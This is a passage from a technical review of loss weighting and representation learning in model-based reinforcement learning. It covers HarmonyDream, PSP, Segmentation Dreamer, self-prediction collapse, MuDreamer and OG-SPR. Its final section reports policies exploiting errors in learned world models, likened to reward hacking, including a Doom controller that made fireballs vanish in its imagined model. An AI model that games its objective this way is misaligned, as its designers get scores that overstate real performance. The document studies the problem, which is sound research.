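About half of HarmonyDream's gain in mean score on Atari 100K, the 26-game test that Ye and colleagues used for EfficientZero, comes from Gopher, where the score rose from 4,936 to 13,043. The median also rose sharply, so other games improved too. The researchers report that HarmonyDream matched or beat DreamerV3 in 23 of the 26 games.

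The 136.5% was a record in 2024 only among agents that don't search ahead when choosing actions, according to Ma and colleagues. EfficientZero, which does search, had reached about 194% in 2021. Other agents have since scored higher. *Enhancing Memory and Imagination Consistency in Diffusion-based World Models* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 186.6% for EDELINE, an agent that uses HarmonyDream's weighting. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 242.8% for EfficientZero V2 in a comparison.

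### Later systems with automatic weights

EDELINE's world model generates the next frame with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. An earlier diffusion agent, DIAMOND, predicted rewards with a separate network, so its image and reward losses shared no parameters. EDELINE predicts both frames and rewards from a shared memory, so the balance between the two losses matters again. It learns weights for these losses but keeps a fixed weight on predicting the end of an episode. The loss printed in the paper uses the first, unrectified version of the log term.

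Lee and colleagues trained EDELINE with and without the learned weights on all 26 Atari games, using three runs per game. The mean human-normalised score was 167.4% without them and 186.6% with them. Scores rose in 18 games, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one:

| Game | Fixed weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 140 | 854 |
| Kung Fu Master | 14,089 | 31,448 |
| Road Runner | 23,273 | 32,020 |
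| Chopper Command | 2,617 | 2,047 |
| Gopher | 7,983 | 6,102 |

In Bank Heist, the version with fixed weights lost track of the player's character, a small figure, in its predicted frames. In Road Runner, it lost details that affect the reward. Both failures fit the explanation that the image loss gives too little weight to small but important objects. But Gopher, the game that improved most when Ma and colleagues added learned weights to DreamerV3, got worse in EDELINE. Some of these differences may be chance, since each game had only three runs. A rule that helps on average can also still hurt in a particular game.

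Mixture-of-World Models uses the rectified formula to balance losses across games. It trains one agent on all 26 Atari games and multiplies each game's total loss by a learned weight, which stops games with large losses from dominating the shared network. Within each game, the image and reward losses keep equal fixed weights, so the method does not correct the imbalance that Ma and colleagues studied. It may even carry that imbalance from one game to another, since a game with a large image loss gets a small weight on its reward loss too.

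When Zhang and colleagues removed the learned weights, training became unstable and performance fell. They attribute this partly to conflicting gradients between games. Changing the weights can determine which game's gradient dominates, but it can't remove the conflict. The full agent averaged 110.4%, close to the 114.2% they got with 26 separately trained agents of an earlier design, and used half as much storage.

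### Detail that is predictable but useless

Raising the reward weight lowers the relative weight of the whole image, including the parts that matter for the task. Suppose 10 of an image's 100 pixels show a running robot and the other 90 show the background. Each pixel has the same weight, so the robot gets 10% of the weight in the image loss, and halving the image weight doesn't change that share. If the background is complex but predictable, the model can still reduce its image loss most by using its capacity on the background.

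Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built a test for this case. They placed the DMC robots in front of 2,500 different backgrounds, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured cells. The time elapsed in the episode (625 possible values) and the agent's previous action (sorted into 4 groups) together determine which background appears. This makes the background completely predictable, but it is irrelevant to the task. They compare it to a person's shadow, which moves in a complicated way but follows from what the person does.

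DreamerV3 learned to reproduce these backgrounds very well, but the robot in its reconstructions became blurred or disappeared into the background, especially when the result of a movement was uncertain. Distractions too random for the model to learn did less harm, because trying to predict them more closely does not reduce the loss.

The researchers' remedy, Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP), gives each pixel its own weight in the image loss. It uses the policy to find out which pixels matter, in four steps:

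1. Add up the components of the policy's average action to get a single number a, and compute how much a would change if each pixel x_j changed slightly. This is the gradient ∂a/∂x_j.
2. Divide the image into objects with Segment Anything, a pretrained model that finds the outlines of objects.
3. Give every pixel in an object the same weight, the average size of the gradient over that object. This smooths out the gradients, which vary erratically from pixel to pixel.
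4. Rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the image, and mix them with a uniform weight:

W″ = 0.9 W′ + 0.1

where W′ is the rescaled weight.

In the example with 100 pixels, suppose the average gradient is 0.9 on the robot and 0.1 on the background. Dividing by the image average of 0.18 gives weights of 5 and 0.56, which become 4.6 and 0.6 after mixing. The robot's 10 pixels then get 46% of the total weight, up from 10%, and the weights still add up to 100. PSP shifts weight between pixels within the image, while HarmonyDream shifts it between image and reward.

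An untrained policy doesn't yet respond to the right objects, so its gradients are close to random. Without the uniform part, the model could neglect an important object because the policy doesn't respond to it, and the policy would then never learn to use it.

PSP also adds a small network that predicts the previous action from the encoded image, and trains the encoder to make this prediction harder. The world model already receives the action directly, so the encoder doesn't need to extract it from the background.

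Hutson and colleagues compared PSP with four agents that learn inside a world model and with DrQv2, which has no world model. Denoised MDPs, one of the four, splits the representation by whether each part is controllable and relevant to reward. The table gives average returns over three runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Agent | Cheetah run, predictable background | Cheetah run, plain | Hopper stand, predictable background | Hopper stand, plain |
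|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 158 | 521 | 5 | 867 |
| Denoised MDPs | 7 | 763 | 2 | 898 |
| PSP | 383 | 712 | 129 | 866 |
| DrQv2 | 565 | 736 | 210 | 753 |

PSP more than doubled DreamerV3's return on the cheetah task with the predictable background and did no worse than DreamerV3 on plain images. Denoised MDPs did well without the background but almost completely failed with it. Methods like Denoised MDPs assume that distractions are unrelated to the agent's actions, its rewards or both, but here the background depends on the agent's action.

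PSP's average on the hopper task combines one run that learned a useful policy and scored 378 with two runs that failed. All 12 runs of the four other world-model agents failed.

DrQv2 outscored PSP on both tasks with the predictable background. DrQv2 trains its encoder together with the policy and has no image-prediction loss, so nothing trains it to model the coloured cells. With a distraction this strong, omitting image prediction worked better than reweighting it.

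The researchers also removed parts of PSP and retrained it on the cheetah task:

| Version | Predictable background | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Full PSP | 383 | 712 |
| Without the action-guessing network | 231 | 654 |
| Without object outlines | 188 | 742 |
| Action-guessing network only | 324 | 674 |
| Policy gradients only | 379 | 418 |
| Value gradients only | 446 | 382 |
| DreamerV3 | 158 | 521 |

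The action-guessing network on its own gave about three quarters of PSP's improvement over DreamerV3. That network suits this test particularly well, because the background reveals the previous action. PSP's overall improvement is therefore weaker evidence for weighting pixels by the policy than it appears.

Gradient weights on their own matched full PSP on the difficult background but did worse than DreamerV3 on plain images. Hutson and colleagues think this is because the plain background never changes, so the policy never learns to ignore changes in it. The policy's gradients there can be large, even though the background doesn't matter. Averaging the gradients over whole objects and adding the action-guessing network largely fixed this.

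Hutson and colleagues also tested PSP against a more ordinary distraction, driving videos that play behind the robot regardless of its actions. PSP raised DreamerV3's average score from 244 to 409 on the cheetah task and from 174 to 418 on the hopper task. They did not compare PSP with HarmonyDream, and Ma and colleagues did not test HarmonyDream with a background that depends on the agent's actions, so we don't know how well it would handle one.

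### Choosing the image targets by hand

If the designer knows which objects matter, the model can reconstruct only those objects. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) did this with Segmentation Dreamer in *Make the Pertinent Salient*. The encoder still receives the full image, but the decoder's target has everything irrelevant blacked out, so the agent needs the masks only during training. The masks can come from the simulator or from a segmentation model that the designer fine-tunes on one to ten labelled images.

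Kim and colleagues tested Segmentation Dreamer on six DMC tasks with driving videos in the background. DreamerV3 failed on all six. With exact masks, Segmentation Dreamer did about as well on most tasks as DreamerV3 did without the videos. The exception was the running cheetah, where it did worse. The mask for that task included the cheetah's body but not the ground, and the researchers suspect that the model needed the ground to predict contact with the feet. A mask that leaves out something relevant can remove useful information from the training signal, whereas PSP keeps some weight on every pixel.

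Automatic masks can contain errors. If the segmentation model misses a leg in one frame, the world model is trained to predict an image without that leg. To limit this, Segmentation Dreamer trains a second decoder to predict the mask itself. Where this decoder marks a pixel as relevant but the segmentation model does not, training ignores the image error at that pixel. With masks from a single labelled image, this correction raised the average return from 486 to 619 on the running cheetah and from 557 to 730 on the running walker.

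RePo, a 2023 method based on DreamerV2, drops image reconstruction. According to Kim and colleagues, it trains the representation to hold as little information about the observations as possible while keeping what helps predict future rewards. It adjusts the weight on the KL loss during training, which Ma and colleagues found brings the KL and reward losses to similar sizes. On DMC Remastered, RePo learned about as fast as HarmonyDream without its image loss, and more slowly than the full HarmonyDream. The agent benefited from predicting images even when the remaining losses were better balanced.

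Methods that use reward to decide what matters have trouble when reward is rare. Until the agent earns some reward, the reward loss contains no information about which objects matter, so multiplying it by 100 doesn't help. Kim and colleagues tested this on a version of the cart-and-pole task that gives reward only near success, again with driving videos in the background. RePo and the three other earlier methods they tested all failed. Segmentation Dreamer learned the task because its masks indicated which parts of the image to represent.

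## Predicting learned features: how representations collapse

PSP and Segmentation Dreamer still predict pixels, but change how much each pixel counts. Self-prediction drops the pixels altogether. The agent predicts the representation that its own encoder will compute from the next observation, as EfficientZero and MR.Q do:

L_self = ‖ g(f(o_t), a_t) − f(o_{t+1}) ‖²

Here f is the encoder, g is the predictor, o_t is the observation and a_t is the action. If the encoder leaves out the moving clouds, the predictor never has to predict them. *JEPA for RL* (Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer, 2025) uses the game Cart Pole to illustrate how much an encoder can leave out. One image of the game has 720,000 numbers, but the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity completely describe the game's state.

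The encoder also produces the target, so training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict, without the agent learning anything about its environment.

### A constant encoder has zero loss

If the encoder outputs the same vector c for every observation, a predictor that always outputs c has zero loss, although the representation contains no information. This is complete representation collapse. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, compare self-prediction with value learning, where the target also includes the network's own output. The value target, r + γV(next state), is tied to the environment by the reward r, a term that self-prediction lacks. For example, if the network gives every state a value of 0, a step with a reward of 1 still produces an error of 1.

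Collapse can also be partial. If the second number in a representation is always twice the first, the two numbers carry no more information than one. Researchers measure partial collapse by the rank, the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. With 50 numbers per representation, the rank is at most 50, and partial collapse may reduce it to a handful.

### Why a value loss may not prevent shrinking

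Adding a value loss rules out a constant encoder if some states are worth more than others, because a constant representation gives them all the same value. But the representation can still shrink.

Suppose the representation is (2, 1) and a linear value head has weights (3, 4), which gives a value of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The predicted next representation is off by (0.3, 0.4), so the squared error is 0.25. Now multiply every representation by 0.1 and the head's weights by 10:

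| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Value head's weights | (3, 4) | (30, 40) |
| Predicted value | 10 | 10 |
| Prediction error | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.03, 0.04) |
| Squared prediction loss | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The prediction loss is a hundred times smaller, but the value loss is unchanged and the agent has the same information as before. A falling prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved.

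Shrinking the representation also changes the balance between the losses. In the encoder's earlier layers, the gradient of the value loss stays the same, because the larger head cancels out the smaller representation, but the gradient of the prediction loss falls by a factor of 100. This has the same effect as dividing the weight on the prediction loss by 100.

A value loss protects even less against collapse when reward is rare. Until the agent earns its first reward, every return it has seen is 0, so a constant encoder with a value head that outputs 0 minimises both the prediction loss and the value loss.

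### Stop-gradient

The most common remedy is a stop-gradient on the target, so that training changes the prediction to fit the target but not the other way round. A constant encoder still has zero loss, but training no longer pushes the encoder towards it in the same way.

An example with one number shows the difference. Suppose every training step starts from an observation of 1, and the next observation is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The encoder multiplies an observation by φ, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The next observation averages 0.5, so the best predictor has p = 0.5 and an average loss of 0.09φ².

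Without a stop-gradient, the slope of this loss with respect to φ is 0.18φ, so each training step shrinks φ. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, φ falls to about 0.16 after 100 steps. The loss falls by 97%, from 0.09 to about 0.0024, although the next observation is no easier to predict.

With a stop-gradient on the target, the slope is 2p(p − 0.5)φ. This is zero when the predictor is at its optimum, p = 0.5, so φ does not change. The stop-gradient works less well when the predictor is away from this optimum. At p = 0.6 the slope is 0.12φ and the representation shrinks, while at p = 0.4 it is −0.08φ and the representation grows.

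### The non-collapse theorem

Tang and colleagues proved a general version of this result under the following assumptions:

- There is a finite number of states, and the encoder is a table Φ with one row for each state and one column for each of k features.
- The predictor is a k × k matrix P, and it is always optimal for the current encoder.
- A stop-gradient blocks the target.
- The policy is fixed, and training moves in infinitely small steps.

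Let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states, and D a diagonal matrix of how often each state occurs in the data. The prediction errors are then

E = D(ΦP − TΦ)

Because the predictor is optimal, changing P can't reduce the loss, which means that ΦᵀE = 0. Training changes the encoder at the rate

dΦ/dt = −2EPᵀ

Multiplying both sides by Φᵀ gives

Φᵀ dΦ/dt = −2(ΦᵀE)Pᵀ = 0

ΦᵀΦ therefore never changes. This matrix determines the length of each feature's column and the angles between the columns, so the features can rotate together, but they can't shrink, and two features that start out different can't become the same.

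Tang and colleagues checked this on 100 randomly generated environments with two features that started at right angles. The features stayed close to right angles when the researchers used both the stop-gradient and an optimal predictor. They began to align when the researchers either removed the stop-gradient or kept it and added noise to the optimal predictor.

The theorem does not show that the features are useful. To show that, the researchers also assume that the features start at right angles to one another with equal lengths, that every state is equally common, and that T is symmetric, so a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse. Under these assumptions, training tends towards the eigenvectors of T with the largest eigenvalues, which capture the most information about how states follow one another, though it may stop before reaching them.

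The theorem also keeps the features different from each other but doesn't guarantee that they distinguish states. In one of the paper's examples, two states swap with a probability of 0.9. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives both states the same number, because a constant is perfectly predictable. With a single feature, the supposedly best representation can't tell the two states apart. With two orthogonal features, at most one can be constant, so the other must distinguish the states.

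In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) call these assumptions "quite strong and impractical", though they find the resulting theory useful. They extend it to agents that use a separate predictor for each action, which is closer to real systems. Suppose one action multiplies a feature by 0.8 and another multiplies it by −0.8. If the predictor ignores the action, these factors average to 0 and the feature doesn't help it predict. With one predictor per action, the feature's usefulness depends on the average of the squared factors, 0.64, so the feature is worth keeping. In their experiments on grid worlds and classic control tasks, conditioning on the action gave better results overall.

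None of these theorems includes a value loss. They explain why representations need not collapse under self-prediction alone, but they don't cover what happens when a control loss also changes the encoder.

### Slow targets, variance penalties and normalisation

Many agents compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, called a target network. Kenneweg and colleagues update theirs after each training step by

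θ̄ ← 0.99 θ̄ + 0.01 θ

where θ̄ stands for the copy's parameters and θ for the encoder's. After 100 steps, the old parameters still make up 37% of the copy. No gradient passes through the copy, so it includes a stop-gradient. It also changes slowly enough for the predictor to keep up, which brings training closer to the theorem's assumption of an optimal predictor.

A variance penalty attacks the constant solution directly. Kenneweg and colleagues add the loss

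L_reg = −min(1, average variance of the features)

where they measure the variance across a batch of observations. A constant encoder has zero variance, so it gives up the full benefit of 1. Shrinking is costly too. If the average variance is 1, multiplying the representation by 0.1 reduces it to 0.01 and raises L_reg by 0.99, far more than the 0.2475 saved on prediction in the earlier example. But the penalty only looks at the average. In a representation of 64 numbers, one feature with a variance of 64 is enough to satisfy it even if the others are constant.

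Normalising representations prevents an agent from reducing the prediction loss by shrinking them. With cosine similarity, for example, multiplying a representation by 0.1 has no effect on the loss. However, the agent can still minimise the loss by mapping every observation to the same vector, so agents that use cosine similarity usually need a stop-gradient as well.

Batch normalisation makes constant features harder to produce. It subtracts each feature's average over a batch of observations and divides by the standard deviation, so small differences between observations become large. Layer normalisation, which DreamerV3 uses, rescales the features within each observation separately, so it doesn't prevent every observation from having the same features.

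### Adding a single loss

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, built an agent to isolate the effect of self-prediction. It adds one loss to an ordinary agent without a world model:

L = L_RL + λ ‖ g(f(o_t), a_t) − sg(f(o_{t+1})) ‖²

L_RL trains the policy and the value function. Setting λ to 0 gives a reward-only agent, and replacing the target with the next observation gives an agent that predicts observations. The three versions learn their policies the same way, so differences in their scores come from the representation.

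The agent has no loss for predicting reward. Ni and colleagues prove that it doesn't need one if its values are optimal and its representation is enough to predict the next representation. The reward is then the current value minus the discounted best value at the next step. For example, if both values are 10 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Neither condition holds early in training, which is a reason to predict reward anyway.

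TD-MPC, an agent that plans with a learned model, does so. Ni and colleagues list it among the agents that combine a value loss, a reward loss and self-prediction:

L = w_z L_self + w_r L_reward + w_v L_value

TD-MPC uses squared error for self-prediction and computes the target with a slowly updated encoder. Its successor, TD-MPC2, also trains without reconstructing observations, and according to Hauri and Zenke it prevents collapse with a predictor and a stop-gradient. The reward and value losses give the encoder task information from the start, as long as rewards are not too rare.

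Ni and colleagues first tested their agent on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where it received joint positions and velocities instead of images. They built it by removing reward prediction and three-step planning from another agent, ALM(3). After 500,000 steps, the simpler agent did about as well as ALM(3) on one robot and better on two others, and it ran 50% faster. It also learned much faster than the reward-only version on these tasks. ALM(3) still did better on the humanoid, the hardest robot.

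They then let gradients pass through the target. Returns fell considerably on every robot. The 50-dimensional representation started at full rank, but its rank collapsed with the squared error, especially for robots with more joints to observe. A stop-gradient or a slowly updated target reduced the damage. The value loss was present throughout but did not prevent partial collapse on its own.

The second test added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As this noise increased, predicting observations became much less effective, while self-prediction declined less. Noise is unpredictable, so an encoder that keeps it makes its own next representation harder to predict. Self-prediction therefore pushes the encoder to discard noise, but it would not do the same for the complicated but predictable backgrounds that Hutson and colleagues used for PSP. Ni and colleagues were surprised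 that the reward-only agent did worst of all, even though it never had to predict the noise. With 128 random numbers, every version did badly on the four-legged "ant".

The third test used 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent sees only a small part of a maze and gets a reward only for completing the task. Self-prediction clearly beat reward-only training, but predicting observations did better still. The observations were clean, fairly small and fully determined by the agent's actions, so they contained little irrelevant detail to take up the predictor's capacity.

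In MiniGrid, when the target came from the current encoder, a stop-gradient reduced the representation's loss of rank during training but did not prevent it. The representation kept its rank with a slowly updated target. The reward-only agent also lost rank. Ni and colleagues recommend starting with a slowly updated target, and choosing self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with rare rewards.

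*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* found that the self-prediction loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and that its effect varied more between environments than any other component's. Averaged over all tasks, the effect was small, but it grew when the agent had fewer samples for each update. The paper recommends testing the loss on the task at hand.

### Using control losses to prevent collapse

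Kenneweg and colleagues tested whether the actor and critic losses can prevent collapse. Their agent played Cart Pole from images, using a 64-number representation of the last three frames, a small predictor and the slowly updated target described above. They ran each of four versions five times for 100,000 steps:

| Losses that train the encoder | Result |
|---|---|
| Actor and critic | Some learning, then a plateau |
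| Actor, critic and self-prediction | Fastest learning, no plateau |
| Self-prediction | Collapse, no learning |
| Self-prediction and variance penalty | No collapse, slow learning |

In the third version, the encoder gave every image the same representation. The prediction loss was low, but the return never rose. The slowly updated target didn't prevent this collapse. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because a large nonlinear encoder and a predictor trained by ordinary gradient steps don't meet its assumptions. In some runs, the representation recovered with longer training.

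The actor and critic losses prevented collapse and made the representation more useful than the variance penalty did. But Cart Pole is a favourable case, because the agent earns a reward for every frame in which the pole is upright, so the critic has rewards to learn from at the start of training. The actor's gradient did no visible harm in Cart Pole, whereas Yarats and colleagues had to block it in SAC.

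*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) applies a similar idea to DreamerV3. It removes the image reconstruction gradients and trains the world model to predict the reward, the value and the agent's previous action. Predicting the action forces the encoder to record what the action changed, even when there is no reward. Hutson and colleagues designed backgrounds that reveal the previous action, and this loss would push an encoder to record them, which is why PSP trains its encoder not to do so.

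MuDreamer keeps Dreamer's KL losses but not the reconstruction that normally offsets their pressure on the encoder, so collapse becomes more likely. Burchi and Timofte replaced one layer normalisation with batch normalisation and reduced the KL weight on the encoder to 0.05. They removed or changed one element at a time and tested each version on 20 robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three runs per task and a maximum score of 1,000:

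| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full MuDreamer | 784.7 | 849.6 |
| Without batch normalisation | 689.5 | 820.7 |
| Without action prediction | 648.0 | 810.8 |
| Without value prediction | 628.8 | 745.6 |
| Without either prediction | 505.4 | 493.2 |
| KL weight on the encoder 0, on the predictor 1 | 713.5 | 824.3 |
| KL weight on the encoder 0.1, on the predictor 0.9 | 673.7 | 845.7 |
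| KL weight on the encoder 0.2, on the predictor 0.8 | 603.9 | 694.5 |

Without batch normalisation, the features became constant on some tasks and the agent failed to learn a representation. On 8 of the 20 tasks, this agent did at least as well as the full agent, which is why the mean fell much more than the median.

The KL weight matters for a similar reason. Doubling the encoder's share from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the mean by 14% but hardly changed the median. At 0.2, the model sometimes lost details such as the floor's texture and the robot's shadow. With no KL pressure on the encoder, the losses spiked during training. The best value is therefore small but not zero, and the range in which the agent works well seems narrow.

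MuDreamer's mean was higher than DreamerV3's published 739.6. With driving videos in the background, it averaged 517.0, compared with 83.6 for DreamerV3. But its losses worked less well in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, where Hauri and Zenke measured a score of 7.3% for MuDreamer, about half of DreamerV3's. They attribute the gap to actions that reveal little about the game's state.

### Training the predictor faster than the encoder

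Hauri and Zenke took a different route with Dreamer-CDP. They use a stop-gradient but no slowly updated target. Instead, they rely on the result by Tang and colleagues that the predictor should stay close to its optimum, and give it a much higher learning rate:

| Part of the agent | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Sequence model and feature predictor | 0.0004 |
| Encoder | 0.000006 |
| All other networks | 0.00004 |

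The predictor's learning rate is about 67 times the encoder's, so it can adapt to the current representation before that representation changes much.

The agent also predicts the features computed from the next image alone, before the memory or any randomness enters, which is a different target from the one in Dreamer's KL losses. The predictor therefore can't do well just by repeating what is already in the memory. The loss is a cosine similarity with a weight of 500, so it can change the total by up to 1,000 per prediction, compared with 2 without the weight.

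On Crafter, removing this loss hurt the agent far more than stopping the reward gradient. So in this agent, unlike in the Cart Pole experiment, reward is not the main thing that keeps the representation informative. The comparison needs some caution because the weaker version lacked only the feature prediction according to the paper's text, but also lacked the KL losses according to a figure caption. Hauri and Zenke don't report a run with equal learning rates, so their results don't show how much the faster-learning predictor contributes.

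### Adding observation prediction back

Self-prediction and observation prediction have different weaknesses, so an agent could use both. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, tested this in August 2026 with an agent called OG-SPR. It learns from images and has no world model for planning or imagined experience. The encoder trains on four losses:

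L = L_value + 0.1 L_image + 1.0 L_return + 5.0 L_self

L_image is the error in predicting the next image, and L_self is the error in predicting the next five representations. L_return trains the network to predict rewards over the next few steps, which gives a steadier signal than the full value target. The policy's gradient does not reach the encoder. The researchers chose the weight of 5 after testing several values on two tasks, then used it for all 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

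Simply adding the losses together didn't work well. Liu and colleagues suspect that self-prediction restricts the shared representation too much, because everything in it has to be predictable several steps ahead. They therefore put a linear layer, called an adapter, after the image encoder and another after the part that combines the state with the action. The self-prediction loss applies to the adapters' outputs, so the layers before them can keep information that this loss would otherwise remove.

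The table shows the results after 500,000 steps. Scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and DrQ-v2, an agent without a prediction loss, gets 1. The last column averages only the middle half of the tasks, which limits the influence of extreme results.

| Version | Mean score | Normalised mean | Normalised mean, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OG-SPR | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| Without image prediction | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
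| Without self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| Without short-term returns | 613 | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| Without adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

Self-prediction contributed more than image prediction. Removing image prediction didn't lower the last column, so image prediction seems to help mostly on a few tasks. The adapters also mattered. Applying self-prediction directly to the shared representation, without adapters, gave a worse mean score than leaving self-prediction out, though it did better on both normalised measures.

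The normalised mean exaggerates OG-SPR's lead because DrQ-v2 scores close to zero on the hardest tasks. On humanoid walking, OG-SPR scored 15 out of 1,000 and DrQ-v2 scored 2, so neither had learned to walk. After two million steps, OG-SPR had a real advantage on that task, scoring 316 while the next best agent scored 54.

Among the other agents, MR.Q had a mean score of 599, DreamerV3 536, DrQ-v2 510 and TD-MPC2 485. TD-MPC2's joint loss therefore does not guarantee fast learning from images, although TD-MPC2 also differs from the other agents in how it chooses actions.

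Liu and colleagues also froze the trained networks and tested how well a linear predictor could recover the robot's physical state from them. The predictor usually recovered the current state better from the version without image prediction, and the next state better from the version without self-prediction. Results for the full agent were close to those of the better version on the current state and often fell between the two on the next.

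The benefit didn't carry over fully to Atari. With about two hours of play per game, OG-SPR averaged 0.81 of the human score, below MR.Q's 0.90 and the 0.93 of an agent that predicts only observations. Liu and colleagues think games with discrete actions may need further changes to the algorithm. They also note that fixed loss weights may not suit every task and suggest adaptive weights as future work.

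## Policies that exploit the learned model

A policy that trains or plans inside a learned model can raise its predicted return while its real return stays the same or falls. This resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. Prediction loss can mislead in a similar way when a representation collapses, because the loss falls although the agent has learned nothing about its environment.

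Three different shortcuts can produce this result:

- **Model exploitation:** the policy settles on actions whose results the model overrates.
- **Prediction error in the reward:** the agent earns reward by seeking out, or avoiding, whatever the model predicts badly.
- **An optimistic model:** training adjusts the model to raise the policy's predicted return, so the model learns to predict good outcomes that don't happen.

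Model exploitation can happen without a shared objective, such as when the model and the policy are separate networks trained one after the other. It only requires choosing the policy by its score in the model.

A policy can also learn to reduce prediction error by choosing predictable actions when the networks are separate, but only if the error is part of the objective the policy maximises. Adding a prediction loss to a control loss doesn't cause this on its own, because the gradient of the prediction loss changes how well the network predicts the stored data and gives the policy no credit for choosing predictable actions.

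Only the optimistic model needs a shared objective, because it arises when a loss that falls as predicted return rises sends its gradient into the model. Most control losses don't push the model toward higher predicted returns. MuZero's reward loss, for example, penalises predictions that are too high as well as those that are too low. Dreamer trains its actor to raise imagined returns, but doesn't use that loss to update the world model.

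### Choosing the best-looking plan

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each truly worth 10. The model scores each plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the chosen plan scores about 12.5 on average but is truly worth 10.

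The overestimate grows with the number of plans and with the size of the errors:

| Plans compared | Apparent value of the best, error 1 | Apparent value of the best, error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 17.7 |

The choice does not lower the return here, since all the plans are equally good. It does when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose there is one more plan, with a true return of 12, that the model scores exactly because similar plans were common in its training data. With an error of 1 on the other 100 plans, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them scores above 12, and the planner then passes over the best plan. Its average return is about 10.2 instead of 12.

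Averaging the scores of four models with independent errors would halve the standard deviation of the error and cut that 90% to about 0.3%. Models trained on the same data tend to share errors, so the benefit is usually smaller. Training a policy also searches far more than 100 possibilities, and it can move step by step towards whatever the model overrates.

### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

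*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case. The agent played a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which it had to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the task.

They trained the agent in three stages:

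1. An autoencoder learned to compress each image into a short vector, using 10,000 episodes of random play.
2. A recurrent network learned from the same episodes to predict the next vector and whether the agent would die.
3. A small linear controller learned to survive inside the recurrent network's predictions. An evolution strategy tried many variants of the controller and moved towards those that survived longest.

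The model and the controller shared no loss, and no gradient passed between them, but the controller still found a way to exploit the model. In some imagined episodes, it moved so that the monsters never fired. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear, which is impossible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the learned model. The model had learned from random play, so it was often wrong in situations that random play rarely reaches. The controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could therefore find actions that pushed the hidden state towards one without fireballs.

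Their remedy was to make the model more random. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution for the next vector, and a temperature setting τ controls how widely the model samples from it. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably, so a trick that depends on one precise error works less reliably. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

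| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the controllers that had nearly perfect scores in the model. According to the longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), the monsters in the model at τ = 0.1 never fire, whatever the agent does, because the samples never reach the part of the distribution where fireballs form. The high scores at that setting therefore come from the absence of fireballs rather than from a trick the controllers learned.

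The best temperature, 1.15, makes the model more random than its estimate of the game, so a less faithful model produced a better policy. Someone choosing the temperature by the score in the model would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst result in the real game. Results vary widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 at τ = 1.15. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this kind of training as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

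### When a model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the real expected return of policy π and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

For example, suppose two policies have true values of 10 and 9. A model that estimates these values as 11 and 12 is exploitable because it ranks the worse policy higher. Estimates of 50 and 40 would be much less accurate but would still lead to the right choice.

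The main theorem applies when the policies under consideration include an open set, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive probability and all policies with similar enough action probabilities. The model is then exploitable unless the policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality. The only other exception is the trivial case in which every policy has the same return, either in reality or in the model.

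The proof compares the gradients of the real and predicted returns with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose these are (1, 2) and (1, −1). Slightly lowering the second parameter then raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Such a change exists at any policy where both gradients are nonzero and point in different directions. If they point in the same direction everywhere, the two rankings agree.

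The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. It still holds when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed, so restricting the choice to good policies doesn't remove the problem. For a finite list of policies, the paper found no general condition that rules out exploitation.

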